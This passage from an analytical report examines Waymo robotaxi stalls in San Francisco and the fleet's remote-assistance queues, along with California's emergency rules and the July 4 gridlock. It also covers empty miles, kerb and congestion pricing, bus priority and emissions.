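That is about 247 after 10 minutes and 154 after 20. If a manager takes half an hour to notice the problem, most of the fleet will already be lost.

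On a normal day, each of the same 500 cars needs help only once every two hours of driving, so together they send about four requests a minute. On average, eight of the 20 assistants are busy and about 492 cars are moving. The staff can keep up until the driving time between requests falls below 48 minutes. Below that, the queue grows even though every car is working as designed.

Four changes to the emergency case show which remedies achieve most.

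| Change | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 400 | 40 minutes |
| 40 assistants instead of 20 | 200 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 1 minute per request instead of 2 | 200 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| One request per hour of driving | 484 | 16 | 2 minutes |
| Only 120 cars in service | 100 | 20 | 2 minutes |

Doubling the staff helps, but it still leaves 300 cars stopped in the road. Software that requests help less often nearly eliminates the problem, so Waymo's update was a sensible response. In the last row, the company parks 380 cars off the street at the start, and just as many cars keep moving as before, because the assistants could never have served more. Withdrawing most of the fleet early therefore frees the lanes with almost no loss of transport.

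These figures assume that requests arrive evenly. Real requests come in bunches, so queues would form even if staff had spare time on average. A company would need more staff, or fewer cars, than the table shows.

The example has one assistant for every 25 cars, compared with one for every 43 in Waymo's published figures. But Waymo's staff can help cars in any city, so many agents could work on San Francisco requests on a bad night. If the 70 or so agents on duty nationally had nothing else to do and spent 2 minutes on each request, they could answer 7,000 requests in 200 minutes. So staff numbers alone don't explain the backlog. The requests may have arrived in a short burst or taken longer than usual, or most agents may have been busy elsewhere. Waymo could settle this by publishing when each request arrived and when it was answered.

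### California's emergency rules

California's legislature had prepared for part of this problem before the power cut. A 2024 law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), set out what companies operating driverless vehicles must do for emergency crews from 1 July 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the detailed regulations on 28 April 2026, as part of a wider revision.

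The company must keep a telephone line open for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads. Remote staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. An official standing beside a car must be able to reach them just as quickly through a voice link in the vehicle. The staff must then be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it themselves as the official directs.

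When there is an emergency geofencing message, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The Robot Report instead described the two minutes as the time cars have to comply. A car stuck in traffic may receive the direction promptly and still be unable to follow it.

The rule on manual overrides applies only to cars "equipped with" an override system, so it does not require a company to install one. If a car has such a system, police and firefighters must have access to it, and the company must train them to use it.

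Police can issue a notice of noncompliance when an autonomous vehicle appears to break a traffic law. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer requests a priority review because the driving seemed dangerous. The regulation attaches no fine to the notice, but the DMV learns of the violation and can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

| Rule | In force on 4 July 2026? | Main limit |
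|---|---|---|
| Answer emergency officials within 30 seconds | Yes, since 1 July | A quick answer may not move the car |
| Issue a geofence order within 2 minutes | Yes, since 1 July | Companies have 30 business days to set up the system |
| Give crews access to manual overrides | Yes, since 1 July | Only if the car has an override |
| Notices of noncompliance | Yes, since 1 July | No fine |

All four rules had therefore been in force for three days when crowds arrived for San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks. Under the geofencing rule, however, a company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information after an official asks to begin sending messages. If the city had first asked on 1 July, companies would have had until mid-August.

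The law also defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action. A fireworks show that the city has planned for months is neither sudden nor unexpected. Gridlock that blocks ambulances might qualify once it begins, but by then cars have difficulty leaving. The emergency power is therefore poorly suited to keeping robotaxis away from a planned event.

Other parts of the regulations deal with the causes of mass stops. Companies applying for a permit must certify that they monitor their cars through a redundant communications network, and explain what happens if the link fails. They must also describe how a failed car will, where practicable, move out of the traffic lanes. Quarterly reports on immobilised vehicles should make it easier to find out how often failed cars do not clear the lanes.

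The DMV can restrict a fleet immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. In November 2026, it used such a power to order Waymo off California's freeways after encounters with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). A regulator could use the same power if a company failed to prepare for emergencies, not only if its vehicles drove badly.

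### The Fourth of July

More than 100,000 people came to watch the 2026 fireworks from the northern waterfront and the Presidio, a former military base beside the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed because the display took place on it. The Presidio has few roads in and out, so a few blockages could trap many vehicles.

ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded. More than 30 got stuck in one parking area and blocked it for hours. Others stood in a line on Edie Road, which leads to an important roundabout. One car carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, and an empty one caught fire. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

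Many people in the crowd lost mobile phone service. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicle safety, told ABC7 that a car without communications cannot get help. He added that Waymo had only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. Such a shortage would create a queue like the one in the example, but in the Presidio, even a car that received an answer immediately had nowhere to go if the road ahead was full.

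*Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo confirmed some cars ran out of battery and needed towing, but has not said how many. A stationary electric car uses little energy, though its computers, sensors and air conditioning still draw power. If they draw 3 kilowatts, four hours in a queue uses 12 kilowatt-hours, a little over an eighth of a 90-kilowatt-hour battery, so the cars that ran out had probably arrived with little charge. A company could prevent most of these failures by recalling cars with low batteries before a large event.

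In mid-July Mayor Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that Waymo cars had struggled with traffic and pedestrians before the fireworks began, then blocked key streets and trapped the city's shuttle buses. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he also cited reports that manual overrides for police and fire crews "did not work as designed". That claim is second-hand, and the cause of any failure is unclear. Crews might have lacked training, the cars might have had no power, or the override might have depended on remote staff who were busy or out of contact. Each cause needs a different remedy, so an investigation should test the overrides under each of these conditions.

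Mayor Lurie wanted a working override system, more openness before and after major events, and proof that companies can handle large disruptions. "Prove it before you deploy it", he wrote in a passage that EVwire quotes. Companies would have to pass tests and exercises before launching or expanding a driverless service.

Waymo said "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted "several" of its vehicles that night. It also pointed to its record at other large events, including the NBA All-Star weekend and World Cup matches, and promised to work with the city on the lessons. Those events show that its cars can cope with some crowds. But "several" understates the number of cars disrupted, which was in the dozens, and after causing a jam in December, Waymo should have expected closed roads and overloaded phone networks at a fireworks show.

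### The city's share of the blame

San Francisco had failed to prepare too. The city's transport agency recorded 41,000 more boardings than on the previous Fourth of July, and half-hour journeys took two or three times as long. The agency apologised for its performance that night. The waterfront near the bridge has no rail line. Its best connection is a bus route with its own lanes that ends near Fort Mason, and most other buses share the road with general traffic. Streetsblog SF's *Lack of good transit is the real culprit* (2026), an opinion article, blames the jam mainly on this shortage of transit.

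In an analysis sent to the city's supervisors, Uber reported that at 9 p.m., 66 percent of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or less, about twice the share on the busiest comparable day the previous October. Uber blamed stalled Waymo cars that had obstructed important roads. But Uber competes with Waymo, its own cars added to the traffic, and slow traffic alone does not show what caused the jam.

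The bus and robotaxi problems probably made each other worse, because people who could not board a bus had more reason to call a car, and the extra cars delayed the buses. Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos only one part of a "stew of bad things" but still wanted state regulators to consider banning them during major events.

A ban is easy to enforce and would have kept the stranded cars out of the Presidio. Smith accepts that a ban might help in the short term but objects to it as a permanent solution, because hospital staff and night cleaners still have to travel during a festival. This objection will become more serious if people give up their own cars and rely on robotaxis. For now, a city can reduce the harm from a ban by keeping robotaxis off only the crowded streets and letting them serve the edge of the area.

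San Francisco did roughly this in October for Fleet Week, when crowds gather to watch naval ships and an air show. It excluded Waymo and Zoox from the Presidio and large parts of the waterfront, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the boundary in the Marina district ran along Lombard Street. The city often sets such boundaries for other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival, but had never done so for Fleet Week. It also added public transport and urged visitors not to drive. Combining these measures was sensible, but it makes the boundary's effect hard to isolate, because the extra buses might have contributed as much to any improvement in traffic since July.

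### Vehicle, fleet or city

The two jams call for different remedies. In December the cars could cross dark junctions but too often waited for permission, so changes to the software and the remote service would have prevented most of the stalls. In July even a perfect driving system would have been stuck behind other vehicles once the roads had filled, so the best remedy was to keep most cars out of the area before the crowd arrived.

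| Problem | In the vehicle | In the fleet | In the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark signals | Cross safely without asking | Answer urgent requests first; park cars early | Batteries for important signals |
| No mobile connection | Leave the traffic lane without help | Use more than one network | Work with phone companies on backup power |
| Crowds and closed roads | Turn back before entering a blocked road | Limit the number of cars and check their charge | More buses, published closures and exclusion zones |
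| An ambulance cannot pass | An override that needs no remote connection | Fast answers and local recovery crews | One shared channel for emergency messages |

Backup batteries for traffic signals would have helped everyone on the road in December, so a city could justify them even without autonomous vehicles. Modern signals use LEDs, which need so little power that a battery can run them for several hours. Robotaxi companies would still have to prepare for dark signals, because batteries run down and an earthquake can knock over the signal itself. Batteries also would have done little in July, when the roads were full.

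The company is responsible for remote staffing, but a regulator can set the standard. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings and Koopman call for additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size. The queue example supports them. A staff that can easily look after 100 cars in a power cut will be overwhelmed by 500, even though each car is as safe as before.

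A staffing rule should require a company to show how many of its cars could request help at once, how long the last one would wait, and at what point the company would begin parking the fleet. The company should repeat the calculation assuming its main mobile network is down. This rule would be better than a fixed ratio of staff to cars, which would not account for how often the cars need help.

Companies and local officials have to do some of the planning together. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and recovery crews, and people who depend on robotaxis to escape. They want local officials to take part because those officials often know the streets best but have the least power over the companies. San Francisco's transportation authority is using a federal grant to work on such procedures with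 neighbouring Contra Costa County. Congressman Kevin Mullin announced a bill in July 2026 that would require robotaxi companies to communicate better with emergency crews, according to The Voice's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that a San Francisco supervisor also proposed fines for companies whose cars impede an emergency response.

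Fines would encourage companies to recover cars faster, but they come after an ambulance has lost time. Koopman suggests that Waymo hold disaster drills at its testing grounds and invite city officials. A useful drill would disable traffic signals, close roads and cut the mobile connection at the same time, as an earthquake might. It would also need enough cars to overload the remote staff, because a drill with five cars would not reproduce the failure that stopped the fleet in December.

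## Traffic, empty miles and the effect of prices

Robotaxis can also slow city traffic when none of them has broken down. How much depends on the miles they add, the travel they replace and the price of using the road. Much of the outcome claim depends on these three factors.

### How automation adds travel

Automation can add travel in three ways. Time in the car becomes less of a burden, because a passenger can read or sleep. People who cannot drive can use a car on their own. The car can also travel empty, for example to collect its next passenger or to avoid a parking fee.

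Transport economists combine money and time in a single figure, the generalised cost of a trip:

G = p + v × t

The generalised cost of a trip is p + vt, where p is the money the traveller pays, t is the trip's length in hours, and v is what the traveller would pay to avoid an hour of it. Suppose a 10-mile commute takes half an hour and costs $4 in fuel and wear, and the driver would pay $16 to avoid an hour at the wheel. The generalised cost is $4 + $16 × 0.5 = $12. In a private autonomous car, the same person can answer emails and would pay only $10 to avoid an hour. The generalised cost falls to $4 + $10 × 0.5 = $9, although the trip is no faster.

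An elasticity measures how strongly travel responds to cost. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 1 percent fall in cost produces about 0.5 percent more trips. For the larger fall in this example,

Q₁ / Q₀ = (9 / 12)^−0.5 ≈ 1.15

so 100 trips become 115. If the car also drives home empty after one trip in five, it adds 230 miles to the 1,150 miles with someone aboard, and total driving rises by 38 percent.

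Extra traffic pushes the cost back up, but unevenly. If the commute slows to 36 minutes, it costs a passenger in an autonomous car $10 and a driver $13.60. The passenger has less reason to avoid the queue, so drivers and bus riders bear more of the delay.

These numbers are illustrative, and they apply to private autonomous cars, which nobody can buy yet. If the robotaxi fare for the same trip were $20, the generalised cost would be $25, and few people who own a car would switch. At today's fares, robotaxis probably take most of their passengers from other taxis, public transport and walking.

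### Waymo's empty miles in California

California requires robotaxi operators to divide their mileage into three periods: waiting or repositioning without a booking, driving to a pick-up, and carrying a passenger. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, counts miles in the first two as empty. From August 2023 to December 2025, Waymo's cars completed 13.8 million trips in the state and drove 86.3 million miles, 53.6 percent of them with a passenger aboard.

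The share was 36 percent in the first month, rose as the service grew, and levelled off at 55 to 57 percent from the middle of 2025. But the distance cars drove to reach each passenger kept falling, and so did the wait between trips. That wait was about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes over the whole period. The miles that cars drove without a booking showed no clear trend.

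Abdelhalim told Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot* that one reason for the empty miles is that Waymo has to send its cars out from depots to cover the service area, whereas Uber and Lyft drivers start from their own homes and so are already spread around. Yet earlier research put the empty share for Uber and Lyft above 40 percent too, so Waymo's is not much worse. The transport writer David Zipper said industry insiders had assured him that robotaxis would make the empty share very low, which has not happened.

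Each trip carried 1.4 passengers on average, and this hardly changed. If parties of different sizes travel similar distances, a Waymo car carried an average of about 0.75 people per mile driven (0.536 × 1.4), compared with one for a private car with only its driver aboard.

Hubbard's newest figures show that the share of miles driven empty rose from 41.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9 percent in the third, and that miles without a booking grew by half. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare new areas, or that the gradual return to freeways left cars poorly distributed. The first cause could persist, while the other two should fade. Empty driving also adds work for Waymo's remote staff. They helped cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so their workload grew with the mileage even though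 rides fell.

### What New York would gain or lose

In July 2026, transport researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans used California's record to estimate how robotaxis would affect New York. The city has none now. *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026) reported that a test of eight Waymo cars there ended on 31 March.

According to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic*, the researchers found that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, and New York's Ubers and Lyfts 0.49. Serving one passenger mile therefore takes 1.71 miles of driving in one case and 1.49 in the other:

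1.71 / 1.49 = 1.148

A robotaxi fleet that replaced those cars and kept the Californian ratio would drive 14.8 percent more miles to provide the same service. If 2,000 robotaxis were added and other taxis made as many trips as before, the robotaxis would add 293,800 miles a day, or about 147 miles per car.

The figure of 0.71 empty miles per passenger mile looks too low beside Abdelhalim's average. That average is 46.4 percent empty miles, or 0.464 / 0.536 = 0.87 empty miles per passenger mile. Most of the difference seems to come from the dates, because Abdelhalim's average includes the inefficient early months and 0.71 is close to the figure for spring 2026.

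| Waymo in California | Miles with a passenger | Empty miles per passenger mile | Extra driving compared with New York's 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to December 2025 | 53.6% | 0.87 | 25% |
| Plateau from mid-2025 | 55–57% | 0.75–0.82 | 18–22% |
| Hunter College and Open Plans | 58.5% | 0.71 | 15% |
| April to June 2026 | 58.9% | 0.70 | 14% |
| July to September 2026 | 52.1% | 0.92 | 29% |

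The 14.8 percent figure thus comes from a good period. Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher responded to the study by saying that the company's empty driving was decreasing over time, which was true until the summer. He also objected that Waymo would never replace New York's whole fleet, since it had about 3,500 cars nationwide and the city has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. A small fleet limits the total extra miles, but it doesn't change the ratio for each car that replaces another.

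A stronger objection comes from Arielle Fleisher, who manages policy research at Waymo. Fleisher argues in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026) that cars in a dense city have a shorter drive to the next passenger, so Californian ratios should not apply to New York. Fleisher also says that roughly 40 percent of ride-hailing miles in general are empty, or 0.67 empty miles per passenger mile. Waymo's 0.71 is close to that figure, and much of the gap between 0.71 and 0.49 may come from differences between the cities rather than from automation. A fair test would compare robotaxis and human drivers in the same districts at the same hours.

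What the passenger would otherwise have done matters more than any of this. The next table uses the 0.71 ratio and ignores the miles people drive in private cars while looking for parking.

| What the robotaxi ride replaces | Driving that disappears per passenger mile | Net driving added |
|---|---|---|
| A ride-hailing car that is empty for 40% of its miles | 1.67 | 0.04 |
| A ride-hailing car in New York | 1.49 | 0.22 |
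| A trip in a private car | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| A walk, a seat on a bus, or no trip | 0 | 1.71 |

Safety also depends on which drivers robotaxis replace. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reports that Waymo's cars have 67 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than New York's for-hire drivers, but about one and a half times as many crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Severe crashes are rare, and New York's slow traffic probably favours its drivers in this comparison, so the second figure is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are dangerous. It does suggest that a city gains less when robotaxis replace professional drivers than when they replace average ones.

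### Parking between rides

A waiting robotaxi adds no traffic if it parks. In California, Waymo's cars spend an estimated 58 percent of their waiting time parked, and the New York researchers calculated that each percentage point less time parked would add 1.5 percent to their empty miles. If the cars could park for only 33 percent of their waiting time, their empty miles would rise by 37 percent, and the 0.71 would become 0.97. A robotaxi would then drive about 32 percent more than New York's current for-hire cars to provide the same service.

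Fleisher replies that policy, not physics, limits the space at New York's kerbs. Taxis have ranks, and Waymo wants cities to issue permits that would let robotaxis wait at the kerb between rides. She writes that Waymo's cars already use off-street lots where they can, and that no more than one waits along any side of a block.

Waymo asked researchers to model the effect of banning cars from waiting at the kerb in San Francisco. According to the software company Autofleet, whose simulator they used, the modelled fleet had 1,700 cars serving 68,000 trips a day. When the researchers banned waiting everywhere, the cars drove over 200,000 kilometres more each day, an increase of nearly 60 percent. When they banned it only in residential areas and metered spaces, empty travel rose by 5.4 percent.

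Chris Kucera, a San Francisco transport campaigner, answers in Streetsblog SF's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026) that no such ban exists, and that robotaxis may already wait in any legal space if they pay the same rates as other cars. Kucera also points out that Waymo funded the study, and doubts Fleisher's claim that a space for waiting robotaxis could bring local shops eight to ten times as many potential customers as a space for private cars, since a robotaxi waiting outside a bakery may drop its next passenger miles away.

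Kucera is right that the total ban is a poor comparison for San Francisco. The smaller result is more useful because it suggests that a city can keep robotaxis out of its most contested spaces without adding much traffic. The simulation supports letting the cars park somewhere, but it doesn't show that parking should be free.

### Households with a chauffeur

Nobody can yet observe how people would use a private autonomous car, so researchers at the University of California used chauffeurs to simulate one for households. *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (Harb, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot in which 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area were offered 60 hours of free chauffeur service in one week. The chauffeur could drive the family or run errands alone. The participants made more trips, especially in the evening and over longer distances, and the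 chauffeur was alone in the car for a substantial part of the driving.

Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) later ran a larger trial with 43 households in Sacramento, reported in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*. Thirty-four households had a chauffeur for 60 hours in one week, and nine had the same for two weeks. An app and a tracking device recorded their travel in those weeks and in ordinary weeks before and after.

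| Change during the chauffeur weeks | |
|---|---|
| Vehicle miles, all households | +60% |
| Vehicle miles, households with retirees | +121% |
| Trips | +25% |
| Public transport trips | −70% |
| Ride-hailing trips | −55% |
| Bicycle trips | −38% |
| Walking trips | −10% |

Over half of the extra miles came from trips with only the chauffeur aboard. Households sent the car on errands, or sent it home after it dropped them off, to avoid a parking fee.

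The experiment measured real trips, which makes it better evidence than a survey about hypothetical cars, but it covered only 43 households for a week or two. People may have saved up errands and visits for the week when they had a driver, which would inflate the increase. They also did not have to buy the car. The experiment could also understate the effect, because a real autonomous car would be available for all 168 hours of the week, and over several years its owner might move farther from work. The 60 percent increase therefore shows that the effect could be large, but it is not reliable enough for planners to use as a forecast.

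Models of whole cities give much smaller numbers. Streetsblog USA's *Academics Agree AVs Will Super-Charge VMT* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington combined 26 earlier studies and estimated that driving would increase by about 6 percent if American cities switched largely to autonomous vehicles, and by more than 5 percent if people shared them. These figures are also predictions, but an opinion article, Streetsblog SF's *We Must Price and Manage the Curb Before Robo-Taxis* (2026), wrongly presents the 6 percent as an effect measured on today's streets. Robotaxis do far too little of America's driving for such an effect to exist yet.

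### Shared fleets in simulation

The most hopeful results come from a 2015 simulation of Lisbon by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body attached to the OECD. The simulation used the city's actual pattern of trips and assigned every car and bus trip to a fleet of self-driving cars. It varied whether strangers shared a car and whether the metro kept running.

| | Metro kept | Metro closed |
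|---|---|---|
| Strangers share rides | Driving up 6% | Driving up 22% |
| One party at a time | Driving up 44% | Driving up 89% |

With sharing and a metro, about a tenth of the existing cars could handle all the trips. That would free a great deal of parking space, but total driving would rise slightly. A second simulation, in 2016, added minibuses that passengers book in advance. In that simulation, driving fell by 37 percent and carbon emissions by about a third.

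In other models, too, fewer cars drive more miles. In the model in *Commuting with Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the number of commuters' cars fell by up to 92 percent, but when each car could carry two people, total miles were still 5 to 6 percent higher than with private cars. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomous Vehicles (SAV) Fleet Management* (2022) cites simulations in which shared fleets needed over 90 percent less parking land but drove 10 to 20 percent more miles.

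The good result in the Lisbon simulation depends on assumptions that California's data do not support. The simulated passengers accepted small detours and shared rides with strangers, whereas Waymo's bookings carry an average of 1.4 people, mostly friends or families who would have travelled together anyway. The model also replaced every private car, but a real city would have both private and shared cars for decades. In the Forum's mixed scenarios, where half of car travel was still in ordinary cars, total driving rose by 30 to 90 percent. The model also kept the number of trips fixed, so it left out the extra trips that people took in the chauffeur experiments.

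Sharing would have to be common before it reduced traffic. *Blueprint for Autonomous Urbanism*, from NACTO, an association of American city transport departments, cites an estimate that even if ride-hailing customers shared half of their trips, the service would still add 2.2 miles for every private car mile it removed. For sharing to become common enough, somebody would have to make shared rides cheaper or faster than solo ones. Lisbon is therefore better evidence of what a city could gain from a redesign than of what robotaxis will bring by themselves.

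### Charging for the road

A road charge adds to the money part of the generalised cost. In the commuting example, the autonomous car reduced the cost of a trip from $12 to $9. A charge of $3 would bring it back to $12 and remove the extra trips. The city would also have $3 per trip to spend on buses, and the traveller would still have a more comfortable ride.

Stockholm provides some of the clearest evidence that charges reduce traffic. The city charged cars for entering or leaving the centre during a trial in the first seven months of 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most of the traffic came back when the trial ended. Traffic fell again after the city made the charge permanent in 2007, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

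In January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan below 60th Street at busy times. New York City's *Central Business District Tolling Program Parking Study* (2026) describes less traffic, faster crossings into the zone and more passengers on public transport. The commissioner who wrote this had long campaigned for the charge, but a result from outside the city's transport department is consistent with this account. *New York’s congestion pricing shaved a minute off ambulance response times* (Gioino, 2026) reports that ambulances now respond about a minute sooner. In San Francisco, stalled robotaxis delayed emergency crews.

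In New York, taxi and ride-hailing passengers pay a small charge for each ride that starts in, ends in or passes through the congestion zone. The charge is $1.50 in an Uber or Lyft. Cars driving around the zone empty incur no charge. If New York admitted robotaxis under the same rule, the charge would discourage rides but not empty driving, so a charge per mile would suit them better.

Commuters' own cars need a different approach. Carnegie Mellon University researchers modelled a city in which every commuter had an autonomous car. Many of the cars drove out of the centre to park after dropping off their owners, which increased driving. In the model's results for Pittsburgh, combining parking fees or congestion tolls with more drop-off spaces reduced the total cost of the system by up to 28.5 percent.

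### Empty miles and the price of the kerb

Several campaigners, including Hatlestad (2026) in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, want a fee specifically on empty miles. Waymo replies that it already pays for the electricity and wear of every empty mile, unlike Uber, whose drivers pay those costs. This gives Waymo a good reason to avoid pointless driving, but it does not pay for the time that others lose behind its cars, which a fee would cover.

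In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 3.9 empty miles for each ride in California. A fee of 50 cents per empty mile would have come to nearly $2 a ride. The company could reduce the charge by parking its cars more, placing depots closer to demand, or keeping fewer cars on the road at quiet times.

The fee also has to reflect the price of kerb space. Suppose a car waits 18 minutes for its next ride, and driving costs the operator 40 cents a mile. Circling at 12 miles an hour during that wait covers 3.6 miles and costs $1.44.

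| Price of kerb space | Cost of parking for 18 minutes | Cost of circling, no fee | Cost of circling, 50-cent fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 an hour | $0.90 | $1.44 | $3.24 |
| $6 an hour | $1.80 | $1.44 | $3.24 |

At $3 an hour, the robotaxi parks. If the city doubles the price to free some kerb space for other users, the robotaxi circles instead and adds to traffic. With the fee on empty miles, it parks at either price. Human drivers also dislike driving in circles for 18 minutes, a deterrent that doesn't apply to robotaxis, so kerb prices alone are a riskier tool for robotaxis than for ordinary cars.

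Kerb prices do affect human drivers. In a trial from 2011 to 2013, San Francisco varied its meter prices by block and time of day so that a space would usually be available. The city's evaluation found that the distance people drove looking for parking fell by 30 percent in the trial areas and by 6 percent elsewhere.

There is less evidence on empty miles. New York tried in 2019 to limit the share of time that ride-hailing cars could spend empty in the busiest part of Manhattan, but a judge struck the rule down before it had been tested. The city's formula for drivers' minimum pay probably has some effect. It gives drivers more per trip when cars are empty for longer, so the companies lose money if they put too many cars on the road. That may help explain the low figure of 0.49. The formula would not apply to a fleet without drivers, but a fee on empty miles could take its place.

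### Room for buses

Bus priority makes the bus faster and more reliable, which lowers the generalised cost of taking it, and protects passengers from a queue they did little to cause. If a robotaxi blocks a lane for 30 seconds in front of a bus with 60 people aboard, they lose a combined 30 minutes.

The *Blueprint for Autonomous Urbanism* calculates that two bus lanes, each with 80 buses an hour, can carry 10,000 people an hour, and that ordinary traffic would need 13 lanes. The comparison favors buses because it assumes more than 60 people on every bus and only about one in each car. But robotaxis would do no better than those cars. If 55 percent of them carry passengers, with an average of 1.4 passengers each, a lane with 800 robotaxis an hour moves about 616 people, and 10,000 people would need about 16 lanes.

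San Francisco opened separate bus lanes on Van Ness Avenue in 2022, and bus journeys there became up to 35 percent faster. The lanes would protect buses from traffic whether or not the cars had drivers. On Market Street, the city removed private cars in 2020 to help buses and cyclists, but partly reversed this by letting Waymo in from 2025. One exemption may do little harm, but every other operator can ask for the same.

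### Energy and emissions

Most robotaxis are electric and have no exhaust, but they still use a lot of energy because they carry computers and sensors and drive many of their miles empty. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) estimates that a robotaxi in continuous use at 30 to 40 miles an hour can drain its battery in about six hours. It then has to drive to a charger, usually without a passenger. The paper therefore treats charging and repositioning as one problem: a car with a nearly full battery should go where demand is likely, while one running low may do better to charge during a quiet hour.

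With a 90-kilowatt-hour battery, six hours at 35 miles an hour means 0.43 kilowatt-hours per mile. At 1.71 miles of driving per passenger mile, that becomes 0.73 kilowatt-hours. If generating each kilowatt-hour releases a quarter of a kilogram of carbon dioxide, the comparison looks like this:

| Vehicle | Carbon dioxide per passenger mile |
|---|---|
| Private petrol car, 25 miles per gallon | 0.36 kg |
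| Electric robotaxi, including empty miles | 0.18 kg |
| Private electric car, 0.3 kilowatt-hours per mile | 0.08 kg |

A robotaxi thus halves a trip's emissions if it replaces a petrol car, and more than doubles them if it replaces a private electric car. If it replaces a walk, all 0.18 kilograms are additional emissions. Cleaner electricity would lower the emissions of all the electric trips, but not the dust from tyres and brakes, which depends on miles driven.

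More driving can cancel a gain in efficiency. Roberton, Schmidt and Stile, in *Emissions from NYC For Hire Vehicle FHV Industry*, found that emissions from New York's taxis and for-hire cars rose by 66 percent between 2010 and 2018 because there were many more cars, even though the average car became more efficient. California's climate plan allows for this problem. Hatlestad notes that it relies on electric cars and on residents driving 25 percent less per person in 2030 than in 2019. Whether autonomous vehicles would be more sustainable, as Floridi hopes, therefore depends on how many miles they add and whose trips they replace.

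### Travel that people could not make before

Some of the extra travel is what the technology is meant to make possible. In the Sacramento experiment, older and disabled participants told Harb and colleagues that the chauffeur had improved their lives. They could go out at night, travel farther, and stop planning their day around a bus timetable. Mileage rose by 137 percent among the households that had driven least, many of which were elderly people or people living alone.

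Some of those miles bring real benefits. A woman who can visit a friend after dark for the first time in years gains far more than a commuter whose car drives home to save $10 on parking, even if both trips add five miles of traffic. Charging both trips the same could make hers unaffordable while barely deterring the commuter. Harb and colleagues recommend limits or charges on empty trips, with allowances for older people, disabled people and those on low incomes. A city could instead charge every car the same rate and give these groups a monthly travel credit. The price would still reflect road use, and officials would not have to judge individual trips.

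Robotaxis help these groups only if they can afford the rides and get into the vehicles. Kucera suspects that the service mostly gives fairly wealthy people another way to travel by car. California's operators report where their trips start and end, but the public version of the data hides these locations, so outsiders cannot check this.

### Rules for autonomous vehicles or for all vehicles

Traffic in New York slowed long before robotaxis arrived. The number of for-hire cars rose from under 40,000 in 2010 to more than 120,000 in 2019. Over roughly the same years, average weekday speeds in Midtown fell from 6.1 to 4.3 miles an hour, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation's *Improving Efficiency and Managing Growth in New York’s For-Hire Vehicle Sector* (2019). The two agencies call the growth in for-hire cars an important cause of the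 slowdown, though not the only one. The city has since restricted new licences, and the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026) still considers congestion and drivers' pay when it reviews the number of licences.

Human drivers caused that slowdown, which is a good argument for rules that apply to everyone. A delivery van, an Uber and a robotaxi delay a bus equally when they stop in its lane. A uniform charge is also harder to evade than a charge on robotaxis alone, which could push passengers from a safer robotaxi into an exempt human-driven car. On this evidence, the outcome claim is right that prices and bus lanes matter, but wrong if it implies that autonomous vehicles created the need for them.

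Automation removes some of the limits on ride-hailing fleets. A conventional fleet needs a driver for every car, and drivers must be paid and can work only so many hours. Keeping a robotaxi on the street for another hour costs little, so a fleet can grow until the roads are full if nobody charges for the space. Cities may not anticipate this growth. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026) reports that city staff rarely have the data to work out how robotaxis affect congestion, and have few tools to manage it. A charge on empty miles would at least require someone to count them, which is easy for robotaxis because the operator already logs every ride.

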